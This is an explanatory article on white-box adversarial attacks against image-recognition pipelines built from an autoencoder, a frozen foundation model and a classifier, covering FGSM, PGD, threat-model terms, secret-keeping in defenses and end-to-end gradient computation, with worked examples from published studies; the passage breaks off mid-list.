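# White-box attacks through a pipeline of autoencoder, foundation model and classifier

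## Adversarial examples and the three-stage pipeline

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning system gives a wrong answer. Typically, a person cannot see the change to a photograph, but it makes an image classifier misidentify an object it had identified correctly. A white-box attacker, who knows the whole system, can calculate which changes do the most harm.

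Early research on these attacks dealt with single networks, but many recognition systems now have three parts. An autoencoder compresses the input and rebuilds it, a foundation model (a large pretrained network reused for many tasks) turns the rebuilt input into numerical features, and a small classifier converts the features into an answer. If A is the autoencoder, F the foundation model and C the classifier, the output for an input x is C(F(A(x))).

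Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple explanation for why tiny changes to an input can have large effects. A linear model multiplies each of its n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every value by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the output rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. This shift grows with n, and a color image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. Random noise of the same size does much less because its effects on the output mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are linear enough to have the same weakness. They changed how GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, classified an image by moving each input value by about the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

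### The perturbation budget

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the stated limit on the change. The attacker may use any input x′ for which ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where the norm ‖·‖ determines how distance is measured. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Papers on images often set ε = 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. Image files usually store each color value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software then rescales to between 0 and 1. With this ε, an attack can change each red, green and blue value by at most 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, about 3 percent of the range, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

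Budgets in different norms permit different attacks. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74. An L2 budget of 1.74 would also let the attacker turn a single black pixel white, which an L-infinity budget of 8/255 forbids. Both norms only roughly approximate what a person would notice, and a robustness figure means little without its norm and ε.

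### FGSM and PGD

To find a harmful change, the attacker needs a measure of how wrong the system is, called the loss L(x, y). It is high when the system's output for x is far from the correct label y. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the system assigns to y. It is about 0.05 when that probability is 95 percent and about 3 when it is 5 percent. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wrote the attacker's problem as finding the change δ within the budget that maximizes L(x + δ, y).

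The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, approximates the answer in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓ L(x, y) has one entry for each input value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, +1 or −1. Multiplying these signs by ε and adding the result to x moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that the method was designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest change that works.

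Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the altered input after t steps and α is the step size. The projection Π returns the input to the budget after each step. For L-infinity it simply clips any value that has moved more than ε from its original. The attacker often starts from a random point inside the budget and may repeat the run from several such points. (The name says "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

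*How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this method against exactly the arrangement C(F(A(x))). Its stronger setting, PGD-20, takes 20 steps of at most ε/10. With ε = 8/255, each step changes a pixel value by less than one brightness level, and the attack has enough steps to reach the limit ε and then adjust the perturbation.

PGD's extra steps make it a much stronger attack than FGSM. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Role of Autoencoders in Adversarial Settings*, attacked an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 5 brightness levels. The classifier's accuracy fell from 89.67 percent to 24.51 percent under FGSM and to 2.58 percent under PGD. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered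 tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. Their evidence came from single networks, and a pipeline can obstruct gradients in ways those networks did not.

### Robust accuracy and AUC

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a system still classifies correctly under a given attack. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but if an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. The measured figure is therefore an upper limit on accuracy under the worst possible change, and when attacks give different figures, the lowest is the one to use. One of the pipelines that Liu and colleagues tested kept 66.05 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks, but only 40.31 percent under PGD-20, so its accuracy under the worst possible change is at most 40.31 percent.

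Medical studies often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC) instead. AUC is the probability that the system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC suits rare diseases because a system could reach high accuracy on them by always answering "healthy". A drop of 0.12 in AUC is not equivalent to a drop of 12 points in accuracy, so results from the two kinds of study can't be compared directly.

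### A chest X-ray in three stages

Published components are enough to sketch a medical pipeline. The first stage could use an autoencoder from *MedVAE*, a family that Varma, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained on about a million medical images. One of these autoencoders encodes a 1024 by 1024 pixel X-ray as a 256 by 256 grid of numbers, a sixteenth of the original size. Its decoder rebuilds a full-size image from the grid.

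The second stage is an image encoder. *Cracks in Embeddings* (Mansur, Yadav and Mishra, 2026) compares four of these for chest X-rays. All four are vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches (here 196 or 256) and produce features that describe the patches in relation to one another. Pooling the patch features gives one vector z for the whole image.

In the last stage, a linear classifier computes W·z + b, where W has one row of weights for each of 14 diseases and b is a list of constants. Mansur and colleagues also placed a small trained network between the encoder and the classifier.

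An attacker changes only the pixels of the original X-ray. This alters the rebuilt picture, the features and the 14 scores. The chain rule gives the gradient of the final loss with respect to those pixels.

### Why builders freeze the foundation model

In most such systems, the builder freezes F, leaving its weights as released, and trains only the small classifier, or head. Builders do this partly because they may have too few labeled examples to retrain a large network safely, since clinical experts have to label medical images by hand and privacy rules restrict sharing. Freezing F also saves computation. *A Benchmark of (MRI-) Foundation Models to Predict IDH Mutational Status* (2026) compares encoders on brain-tumor scans. The researchers ran each encoder once per patient and scan type, stored the features and trained a single linear layer on them.

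Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs, takes even more compute than ordinary training because it has to generate new attacks throughout. Liu and colleagues cite a case in which a modest network needed one hour of ordinary training on one GPU and more than 20 hours of adversarial training. Few users of a foundation model have the compute for such an increase on a network hundreds of times larger.

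A linear head can only use what the frozen features already contain, but freezing the foundation model sometimes barely reduces accuracy. For detecting a collapsed lung, *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.964 for a linear head on frozen features and 0.965 after retraining the whole model. The loss can also be large. On kidney CT scans, *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026) reports 0.605 for the best frozen features and 0.840 after full retraining.

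A model that withstands ordinary image damage can still be vulnerable to attack. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) trained a head on frozen features from DINOv2, a public vision model. The system, which had no autoencoder, scored 96.3 percent on clean images, 95.8 percent after heavy JPEG compression and 0.0 percent under a gradient attack that typically changed pixel values by about 1 percent of their range.

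### Two reasons for putting an autoencoder in front

Many builders add an autoencoder for reasons other than defense. Varma and colleagues used autoencoders to cut storage by a factor of up to 512 and raise throughput by a factor of up to 70. On five X-ray and mammogram tasks, classifiers that took the 16-fold compressed code as direct input reached an average AUC of 0.695, compared with 0.692 for full images. At 64-fold compression, the average dropped to between 0.634 and 0.647. Other autoencoders tokenize, which means they replace each part of the code with the nearest entry in a fixed list called a codebook.

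The other reason for using an autoencoder is defense. In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) assume that natural images occupy a thin region, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel combinations, and that adversarial examples usually lie just off it. An autoencoder trained only on normal images should rebuild a nearby abnormal input as a normal one. A narrow code helps because it has no room for irrelevant detail. For this purpose, Sahay, Mahfuz and El Gamal (2018), in *Combatting Adversarial Attacks through Denoising and Dimensionality Reduction*, compressed the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit to 64 numbers. Designers still propose the approach, for instance in *Causal AI-Driven Secure mmWave Beam Alignment with Defensive Variational Autoencoders* (2026), which is about aiming radio beams.

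The argument is stronger for random noise than for a deliberate attack, as a linear autoencoder shows. Suppose its code keeps 64 of the 784 independent directions in the input and the decoder restores those exactly. Random noise spreads evenly over all the directions, so the autoencoder removes about 92 percent of its squared length. An attacker can instead build a change entirely from the 64 kept directions, and the autoencoder then removes none of it. A real autoencoder is not linear, but its code must still record the differences between classes, or the classifier could not work. This doesn't settle whether a change small enough for the attack budget can survive the encoding and still mislead the classifier.

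In the first experiments, such changes were easy to find. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, trained an autoencoder to restore attacked digits, and it corrected at least 90 percent of the errors. When they attacked the autoencoder and classifier as one network, the attack succeeded with average distortions of 0.038 to 0.051, smaller than the 0.084 to 0.098 for the classifiers alone. Meng and Chen also found that an attack computed on their combined system fooled it every time.

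An image change that defeats an autoencoder and classifier together may hardly affect the classifier alone. In *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020), attacks through an autoencoder and a CIFAR-10 classifier cut accuracy to almost zero. When the same altered images went straight to the classifier, its accuracy fell only from 93.15 percent to 90.57 or 92.26 percent, depending on the attack, so the autoencoder had made a nearly harmless change damaging.

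Researchers disagree about how training an autoencoder without class labels affects robustness to attack. Gu and Rigazio suspected that it creates blind spots, since the training doesn't take into account which details matter to the classifier. Kim and colleagues concluded instead that features learned without labels are harder to attack through labels. When the attack used gradients through both networks and a budget of 20 brightness levels, their autoencoder raised accuracy under PGD on handwritten digits from 30.63 to 71.24 percent. At 80 levels, however, accuracy with the autoencoder was only 2.45 percent, and on CIFAR-10 at 5 levels it rose only from 2.58 to 5.14 percent. Their explanation may hold for simple images and small budgets, but it does not extend far beyond them.

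Liu and colleagues tested the full three-stage pipeline on CIFAR-10 with a frozen foundation model, a linear classifier and ε = 8/255.

| Autoencoder in front | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.56 | 1.19 |
| Trained to rebuild clean images | 90.93 | 4.95 |
| Trained to rebuild attacked images well | 87.96 | 7.73 |
| Trained to give clean and attacked images similar codes | 79.31 | 40.31 |

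The third row is surprising, but Liu and colleagues prove that accurate rebuilding is not enough for the defense. They construct a case in which the rebuilt image is almost perfect under attack but the classification loss is still large, because the later stages are sensitive to the small error that remains. Training for similar codes works much better but lowers clean accuracy by 12 points. Even then, the attack changed the pipeline's answer from correct to wrong on roughly 39 percent of the test images.

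## What a white-box attacker is assumed to know

A white-box attacker knows the complete pipeline C(F(A(x))), including the architecture and weights of the autoencoder A, the foundation model F and the classifier C, any step that resizes or filters the image, and every defense. The attacker can therefore run an exact copy of the pipeline in private and use it to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.

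Researchers assume the attacker has full knowledge because it helps them look for the worst case, though real attackers may know much less. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses, gives the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1 percent chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who has the weights can search for one directly.

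### Knowledge, powers and goals

A threat model states what the attacker knows, what the attacker can do and what counts as success. "White-box" describes only what the attacker knows. The attacker can read the weights but can't change them or plant a flaw during training. In the pipeline, the attacker may change only the original image x, by at most ε. An attacker with a copy of the pipeline can work out which change to the features would fool the classifier, but still has to find pixels that produce it. Altering the features directly in an experiment gives the attacker extra power and tests only the classifier C.

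Carlini and colleagues point out that most studies also assume, often without stating it, that the attacker edits the input values directly. For an X-ray, this means changing the image file after the scan. An attacker who could only place an object in front of the scanner would have less power, even if they knew the weights equally well.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, argue against artificially limiting the attacker's computation. A defense that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. Carlini and colleagues add that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. This matters for a pipeline with a large foundation model, where each step takes a lot of computation and a researcher is tempted to stop after a few, even though an attacker could continue.

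Attackers' goals also vary. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. Sometimes only one kind of error matters. A malware author, for example, wants a malicious program to be classified as harmless and gains nothing from the reverse. Athalye and colleagues used targeted attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, because its classes include many similar dog breeds, and making a classifier mistake a German shepherd for a Doberman would show little. Targeted attacks are harder, so their success is stronger evidence against a defense. Resisting untargeted attacks is therefore a stronger claim for a defense than resisting targeted ones.

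### What may be known or secret

Athalye and colleagues noticed that researchers were using "white-box", "grey-box", "black-box" and "no-box" in several senses. Instead of defining the words again, they listed what a defender might reveal or keep secret:

- the model's architecture and its weights
- the training algorithm and the training data
- the randomness used when the system runs, either the values drawn or only their distribution
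- if the weights are secret, whether the attacker can submit inputs and see the outputs, and whether those outputs are detailed scores or only the top label

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" argues that any convincing threat model must at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and submit inputs. The paper's white-box attacker also has all the weights and knows the distribution of any randomness used at test time, but not the values drawn.

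Some definitions of a white-box attacker also include knowledge of the training data; *Divided We Fall* (2025), for example, assumes full knowledge of it. An attacker who has the weights can compute gradients without the data, because the chain rule uses only the network and the current input. The data are more useful to an attacker who lacks the weights of some stage and has to train a substitute.

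The table below applies the four main terms to the pipeline. The gray-box row shows a common case, in which the builder keeps the autoencoder's weights secret. Other gray-box attackers know only the foundation model, because it is public.

| Attacker | Autoencoder A | Foundation model F | Classifier C | Typical attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Design and weights | Design and weights | Design and weights | Follow the gradient through all three stages |
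| Gray-box | Design, but not weights | Design and weights | Design and weights | Train a substitute for A and attack through it |
| Unaware | Does not know it exists | Design and weights | Design and weights | Attack C(F(x)) and hope the change survives A |
| Black-box | No weights | No weights | No weights | Submit inputs and study the outputs, or attack a substitute for the whole pipeline |

A black-box attacker may still know the general design. Carlini and colleagues consider it unreasonable to assume that a defense algorithm will stay secret, even in a black-box threat model.

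### One attacker, several names

Papers often use these terms differently, and the attacker who doesn't know about the defense has the most names. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), by Carlini and Wagner, uses "zero-knowledge" for this attacker, who attacks the unprotected classifier. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses both "oblivious" and "black-box". *Keep It Real* (2025), by Räber, Aczel and colleagues, places image-compression models in front of classifiers. It also uses "black-box", although the attacker may use the classifier's gradients. Its "gray-box" attacker can run the defense but can't compute gradients through it.

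In *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness*, Sivamani (2019) calls an attacker who is unaware of the defense "grey-box" and credits the scheme to Carlini and Wagner. But Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge attacker knows that the defense exists and how the defender trained it, and lacks only the trained detector and the exact training data.

The term "grey-box" can make a result look stronger than it is. Sivamani trained an autoencoder to clean images before classification and reported 38.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a grey-box PGD attack, compared with 16.1 percent without the autoencoder. The threat model assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the autoencoder, so the result does not show how the defense performs against an attacker who tries to get past it. Sivamani also argues that the defense is hard to attack end to end because training used an extra network to compare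 image features. That network is not used after training, so a white-box attacker could leave it out and compute gradients through the autoencoder and classifier alone.

The term "white-box" can be loose. In *SoK*, a survey of security in machine learning, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) apply it to an attacker with "some information" about the model or its training data. An attacker who knew only the type of network would meet that definition. Readers therefore have to check which weights the attacker had and which stages the gradient passed through.

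Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying unaware attackers, since resisting them is a bare minimum. They report that Carlini and Wagner's 2017 paper included the zero-knowledge setting only to show that some defenses failed even there, and they now discourage others from citing that paper to support using the setting. The images described earlier support their position. These images fool the autoencoder and classifier together but barely affect the classifier alone, so a test that leaves out the autoencoder can't find them.

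### From white-box to black-box robustness

According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), white-box tests are the most common kind in research on adversarial robustness because they allow the strongest attacks. Carlini and colleagues state that robustness in a white-box evaluation implies robustness to black-box attackers, but not the other way around.

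Let V be the share of test images for which the pipeline gives the right answer to every possible x′ within the budget ε. V depends on the pipeline, the images and the budget, but not on what the attacker knows. If V is 60 percent, then 60 percent of the images have no adversarial example within ε, so neither a black-box attacker nor one with unlimited knowledge can push accuracy below 60 percent with that budget.

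A white-box attacker has a private copy of the pipeline and can use it to do anything a black-box attacker can, such as submit inputs or train substitute models. The best white-box attack is therefore at least as strong as the best black-box attack.

Experiments, however, measure accuracy under particular attacks. Write R_white for the accuracy under the white-box attack that a researcher ran and R_black for the accuracy under some black-box attack. Then

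R_white ≥ V and R_black ≥ V,

but neither inequality determines which of the two figures is lower. A high R_white protects against black-box attackers only if it is close to V, which means that the white-box attack must have come close to the worst case. A weak attack doesn't meet this condition, however much its designer knew.

The condition fails for thermometer encoding, a defense that Athalye and colleagues examined. It replaces each color value with a row of ones followed by zeros, with more ones for higher values. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Because the output jumps from one pattern to another, ordinary gradients don't work, so the defense's designers built a special white-box attack. On CIFAR-10, with adversarial training added and ε = 0.031, accuracy was 80 percent under this attack but only 67 percent on adversarial examples that the designers had made on a different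 model and transferred. The transfer attack lowered accuracy further despite using less knowledge of the model, so 80 percent could not have been near the worst case. Athalye and colleagues then used a better approximation of the gradient and reduced accuracy to 30 percent.

The two attackers also need the same goal and the same budget, measured in the same norm. Carlini and colleagues accept that results outside the stated budget are useful, but they don't count them as breaking the defense, because its designers never claimed it would resist such changes.

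Resistance to black-box attacks is much weaker evidence of robustness than resistance to white-box attacks. A black-box attack may fail because the attacker has too few queries or a poor substitute model, and someone with the weights could still find an adversarial example that the first attack missed.

### Which secrets are acceptable

A defender can still keep a secret from an attacker who is assumed to know the full system. Cryptographers publish their algorithms and hide only the keys, following Kerckhoffs' principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning and set two conditions for a secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily after a leak, and an attacker must not be able to learn anything about it by submitting inputs.

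For example, a defense fails if it adds the same secret list of numbers to the classifier's output every time. An attacker can compute what the output should have been and subtract it from the output returned, which leaves the secret list.

Random values that the defender draws afresh for each input are a better candidate for secrecy. Some pipelines add noise to the image or choose one of several autoencoders at random. A white-box attacker knows how the pipeline makes the draw, for instance that it picks each of two autoencoders half the time, but must usually submit the image before the draw takes place. A random seed that the builder sets once and reuses acts like another weight, so a white-box attacker should have it unless the builder can justify treating it as a secret key.

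The difference between knowing the distribution and knowing the values can be large. Suppose that for a certain image, one change fools autoencoder A₁, another fools A₂ and no change within the budget fools both. An attacker who learns the choice in advance always succeeds. An attacker who knows only the probabilities succeeds half the time. In general, let s(δ, r) be 1 if the change δ fools the pipeline when the random values are r, and 0 if it does not. Then

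E_r[ max_δ s(δ, r) ] ≥ max_δ E_r[ s(δ, r) ],

where E_r is the average over the random values. The left side is the success rate of an attacker who sees r before choosing δ, and the right side is the best possible rate for one who must choose first.

A threat model for a random pipeline should also state how many times the attacker can submit the image. If each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success and the attacker needs to succeed only once, five attempts raise the chance to about 97 percent.

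Hiding the random values from an attacker doesn't always help. Athalye and colleagues attacked a defense that randomly resizes each image and pads its edges. They used only the distribution of the random values, and counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs. Accuracy still fell to 0.0 percent, from the 32.8 percent that the defense's designers had reported under their own strongest attack. Knowing the exact values would have added little, because many of the altered images fooled the classifier for nearly every random draw.

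### A secret autoencoder

For MagNet, the autoencoder defense introduced earlier, Meng and Chen assumed a gray-box attacker who knows everything about the defense, including its network structure, training set and training procedure, except its parameters. They prepared eight autoencoders for CIFAR-10 and had the system choose one at random, reasoning that the attacker could not predict the choice and could not feasibly fool all eight.

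By the two conditions above, this looks like a reasonable key, because a defender can train a new autoencoder after a leak and nothing suggests that its weights are easy to extract through queries. But Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, defeated the defense without learning the secret. They trained 32 autoencoders and searched for a small change to the input that fooled the classifier through all of them. To make the change more likely to work on networks they had never seen, they also required it to fool the classifier by a margin of confidence and made their copies of MagNet's detectors stricter than the real ones.

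The attack worked on the defender's autoencoders for 99 percent of handwritten digits and 100 percent of CIFAR-10 images. MagNet modestly increased the average L2 distortion the attack needed, from 1.64 to 2.25 on digits and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. The attack looked for the smallest change that worked instead of keeping to a fixed ε, so MagNet could still have stopped some attacks limited to a small ε.

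Besides meeting the two conditions, a good key should become useless to an attacker once it is replaced. This is true of an encryption key, but a new autoencoder from the same training procedure shares most of the old one's weaknesses. Each training run is in effect a random draw from the autoencoders the procedure can produce, and an attacker who knows the procedure can train their own.

*On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* later showed that MagNet fails even against attackers who know nothing about the defense. An older attack by Carlini and Wagner had failed in the same setting, so the newer result came from a different method of attack.

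### Robustness Tokens

A more recent defense, *Robustness Tokens* (Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy, 2025), puts the secret inside the foundation model. Vision transformers represent each image patch as a vector called a token. The defense adds ten secret tokens to the sequence of patch tokens and trains only those, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. The training aims to keep the features of clean images as they were and to move the features of attacked images back toward those of the clean originals. The system has a foundation model and a linear classifier, but no autoencoder.

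Pulfer and colleagues describe the attacks as white-box because the attacker knows the original model and its training data, and because the tokens alter only the input to the transformer. Under PGD with ε = 8/255, the largest DINOv2 model's accuracy on ImageNet was 0.3 percent without the tokens and 63.1 percent with them. Its accuracy on clean images hardly changed, from 85.2 to 85.6 percent.

But the attacks were computed on the model without the tokens, which affect every answer the protected system gives. By the definition used here, the attacker is therefore unaware of the defense. The same is true of the AutoAttack tests, where the next-largest model improved from 1.8 to 60.1 percent.

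The tokens could serve as a key, since the design is public and a defender can replace them in under 200 training steps, or about 6,200 gradient computations according to Pulfer and colleagues. But an attacker could also train many sets of tokens quickly and look for a change that defeats them all, as Carlini and Wagner did with autoencoders. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but note that an attacker would have to guess how many tokens the defender used, their values and their layers. Their results suggest that the number is less of an obstacle, because a single token already corrected the features considerably and more than ten brought little or no further gain.

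Only the tokens remain secret now that the design is published, but the experiments treated the whole defense as secret. The 63.1 percent figure measures protection against attacks transferred from the public DINOv2 model. It does not measure protection against an attacker who has the tokens, or even one who trains a similar set.

### ZePAD

ZePAD, the system in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026), protects the same two stages with three encoders that run side by side, each with its own classifier. The defender retrains two public encoders on attacked images and trains the third locally on clean images. ZePAD then combines the three classifiers' predictions, giving more weight to the more confident ones.

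Most of the experiments use what Lei and colleagues call a semi-black-box attacker, who knows the training method and training data of one public encoder. Their white-box attacker also has the other public encoder. The description gives this attacker access to "all models used" in the public branch but elsewhere mentions only the pre-trained models, so it is unclear whether the attacker gets the retrained weights. It doesn't list the local encoder or the three classifiers as available to the attacker. By the definition above, this white-box attacker is a gray-box one.

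The main attack, AdvEncoder, would make little use of further knowledge because it is designed to disrupt a public encoder without knowing the final task. A full white-box attack would instead follow the gradient through all three encoders, their classifiers and the rule that combines them.

The results also give reason to doubt that the attack came near the worst case. A well-designed attack should not get weaker when the attacker knows more, since the attacker can ignore the extra knowledge. Yet with encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of 10/255, average accuracy under attack was higher against the better-informed attacker on four of the six test datasets. On traffic signs it was 80.73 percent, compared with 74.93 percent in the semi-black-box setting. The extra knowledge did seem to help on a 20-class subset of ImageNet, where accuracy was 52.35 percent, compared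 with 62.48 percent in the semi-black-box setting. The comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments used different combinations of encoders.

Lei and colleagues argue that their white-box setting is already the hardest case for a defender, because a real attacker could hardly tell which two public encoders the defender had chosen. But that choice is part of the system's design, and it may not be hard to guess. The eleven training methods they tested allow only 55 pairs, and an attacker could try to fool many pairs at once, although the full range of public encoders is much larger. The local encoder's weights are more like a secret key, since the defender can train new ones. Whether keeping them secret would protect the system depends on how well an attack on a substitute encoder transfers to the real one, and an attacker with similar data could train a substitute.

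## How the gradient is computed through every stage

To attack the pipeline C(F(A(x))), a white-box attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the original image. By the chain rule, this gradient is a product with one factor for each stage. If the attacker's code omits the autoencoder's factor, it computes the gradient of a different system, and the altered images may fail against the real one. Several defenses published between 2017 and 2020 looked strong because the attacks used to test them made this mistake.

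### From the chain rule to a backward pass

The autoencoder rebuilds the image x as r = A(x), the foundation model computes the features z = F(r), and the classifier computes the scores s = C(z). The Jacobian of a stage is the matrix of its partial derivatives. In the autoencoder's Jacobian J_A, the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which value i of the rebuilt image changes with value j of the original. A very small change δ to the original image changes the rebuilt image by about J_A δ, the features by about J_F J_A δ and the scores by about J_C J_F J_A δ.

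Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores. The loss then changes by about gᵀ J_C J_F J_A δ. The gradient with respect to x is the vector whose dot product with δ gives this same number, so

∇ₓ L = J_Aᵀ J_Fᵀ J_Cᵀ g,

where ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places. Each Jacobian depends on the values that reach its stage, so the attacker needs J_A at x, J_F at the rebuilt image A(x) and J_C at the features F(A(x)).

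With cross-entropy loss and a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, the vector g is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct class. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first class is correct, g is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1).

The Jacobians are much larger. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so J_A has about 22.7 billion entries and would fill about 90 gigabytes. Software such as PyTorch never builds J_A. It starts at the output and multiplies g by J_Cᵀ, the result by J_Fᵀ, and that result by J_Aᵀ. Each multiplication is called a vector-Jacobian product. The first produces a vector with one number per feature, the second a vector with one per value of the rebuilt image, and the third a vector with one per value of the original image.

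Inside a stage, the software does the same thing layer by layer, with a fixed rule for each kind of layer. For a linear layer with weights W, it multiplies the incoming vector by Wᵀ. For a ReLU layer, which replaces negative values with zero, it keeps the entries where the layer's input was positive and sets the rest to zero. Many of these rules use values from the forward run, so the software has to store them, which can exhaust the memory when a purifier has many steps.

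Working backward is efficient because the loss is a single number. One backward pass gives its derivatives with respect to all 150,528 input values and takes a few times as much computation as one forward run. Working from the input toward the output would take a separate pass for every input value.

### The attack loop

An end-to-end PGD attack uses the gradient as follows:

1. Copy the original image x. If the attack uses random starts, add a random change within ε.
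2. Run the copy through every stage, including any resizing and normalization, and compute the loss.
3. Run the backward pass from the loss all the way to the copy's pixel values.
4. Take one PGD step of size α, then clip the result to the budget and to the valid range, usually 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the chosen number of steps, then start again from another random point.
6. Submit the finished images to the pipeline exactly as it runs in use. The attack succeeds if any of them gets a wrong answer.

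For a targeted attack, the loss in step 2 uses the class the attacker wants, and step 4 moves the values in the opposite direction to lower that loss.

### A worked example

Suppose an input has only two values, which may be negative. The autoencoder encodes the input as the single number u·x, where u = (0.6, 0.8), and decodes it as A(x) = u(u·x), the part of the input that lies along u. The foundation model doubles the first value and leaves the second alone, so F = diag(2, 1). The classifier multiplies the two features by 0.5 and −0.5 and adds the results to get a score. The classification is correct when the score is positive. The input is x = (0.5, 0.1), and the attacker may change each value by at most ε = 0.4.

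Without the autoencoder, the score is x₁ − 0.5x₂, or 0.45. Its gradient is (1, −0.5), so the attacker lowers the first value and raises the second. The perturbation (−0.4, 0.4) lowers the score to −0.15, which gives a wrong answer.

With the autoencoder, u·x is 0.38, the rebuilt input is (0.228, 0.304) and the score is 0.076. Adding the same perturbation raises u·x to 0.46 and the score to 0.092, so the attack moves the pipeline further toward the correct answer. A tester who stopped here would report that the autoencoder had defeated the attack.

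The end-to-end attacker multiplies (1, −0.5) by J_Aᵀ. The rows of J_A are (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and the matrix is its own transpose. The product is

(0.36 · 1 − 0.48 · 0.5, 0.48 · 1 − 0.64 · 0.5) = (0.12, 0.16).

Both entries are positive, so the attacker lowers both values. The score falls by 0.4 · (0.12 + 0.16) = 0.112, from 0.076 to −0.036.

| Perturbation | Score without autoencoder | Score with autoencoder |
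|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.076 |
| (−0.4, 0.4), from the gradient of F and C | −0.15 | 0.092 |
| (−0.4, −0.4), from the gradient of the full pipeline | 0.25 | −0.036 |

Each perturbation fools only the system whose gradient produced it.

Because this pipeline is linear, the smallest ε that changes the answer is the clean score divided by the sum of the absolute gradient entries. This is 0.45 / 1.5 = 0.30 without the autoencoder and 0.076 / 0.28, or about 0.27, with it. The autoencoder reduces the score's sensitivity to the input, but it reduces the clean score by a slightly larger factor, so the full pipeline is a little easier to attack. In a real network the gradient changes with the image, so the attacker recomputes it at every step.

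### Where the chain can break

Gradients still pass through the foundation model when it is frozen. Suppose a linear layer has weights W and input v, and the gradient at its output is h. Training uses the gradient for the weights, h vᵀ, while the attacker uses the gradient for the input, Wᵀ h. Freezing the layer skips only the calculation of the weight gradient.

*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense for CLIP, a public model that classifies an image by comparing its features with those of text descriptions. Its threat model assumes an attacker who differentiates the full defense, including its "frozen-but-differentiable" encoders. The system has no autoencoder, but its gradient is more complicated than a single chain because the image features are compared with the text and also adjust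 the text descriptions. The full gradient is the sum over all these routes, so an attack that treated the descriptions as fixed would compute only part of it.

Code can also break the chain by accident. The backward pass can only follow operations that the software recorded during the forward run. Programs that extract features often switch recording off to save memory, and a "detach" command returns a result without the record of how it was computed. If the classifier was trained on stored features, those features have no recorded link to the pixels, so the attacker has to run the foundation model again with recording on.

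A complete break often causes an error message, which at least alerts the attacker. Other breaks let the program continue:

- If the attack code replaces a missing gradient with zeros, the image never moves from its starting point, and the pipeline looks almost perfectly robust.
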